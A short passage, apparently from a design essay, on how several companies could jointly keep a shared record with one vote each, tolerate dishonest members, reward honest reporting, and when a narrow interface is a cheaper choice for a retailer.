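If the companies still do not trust any one of them to keep the record, they could keep it jointly, with one copy and one vote per company. Four companies could tolerate one that lies, and seven could tolerate two. Ordinary software should run the agreement procedure, and the companies would need a contract, which would place the system under federated governance. They would also have to make honest reporting worthwhile for members that are merely selfish, since more than a third of the members might be. A joint record makes most sense when several companies depend on it equally. For a retailer that mainly needs quantities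 and delivery dates, the narrow interface is cheaper and gives an untrusted agent much less to exploit.
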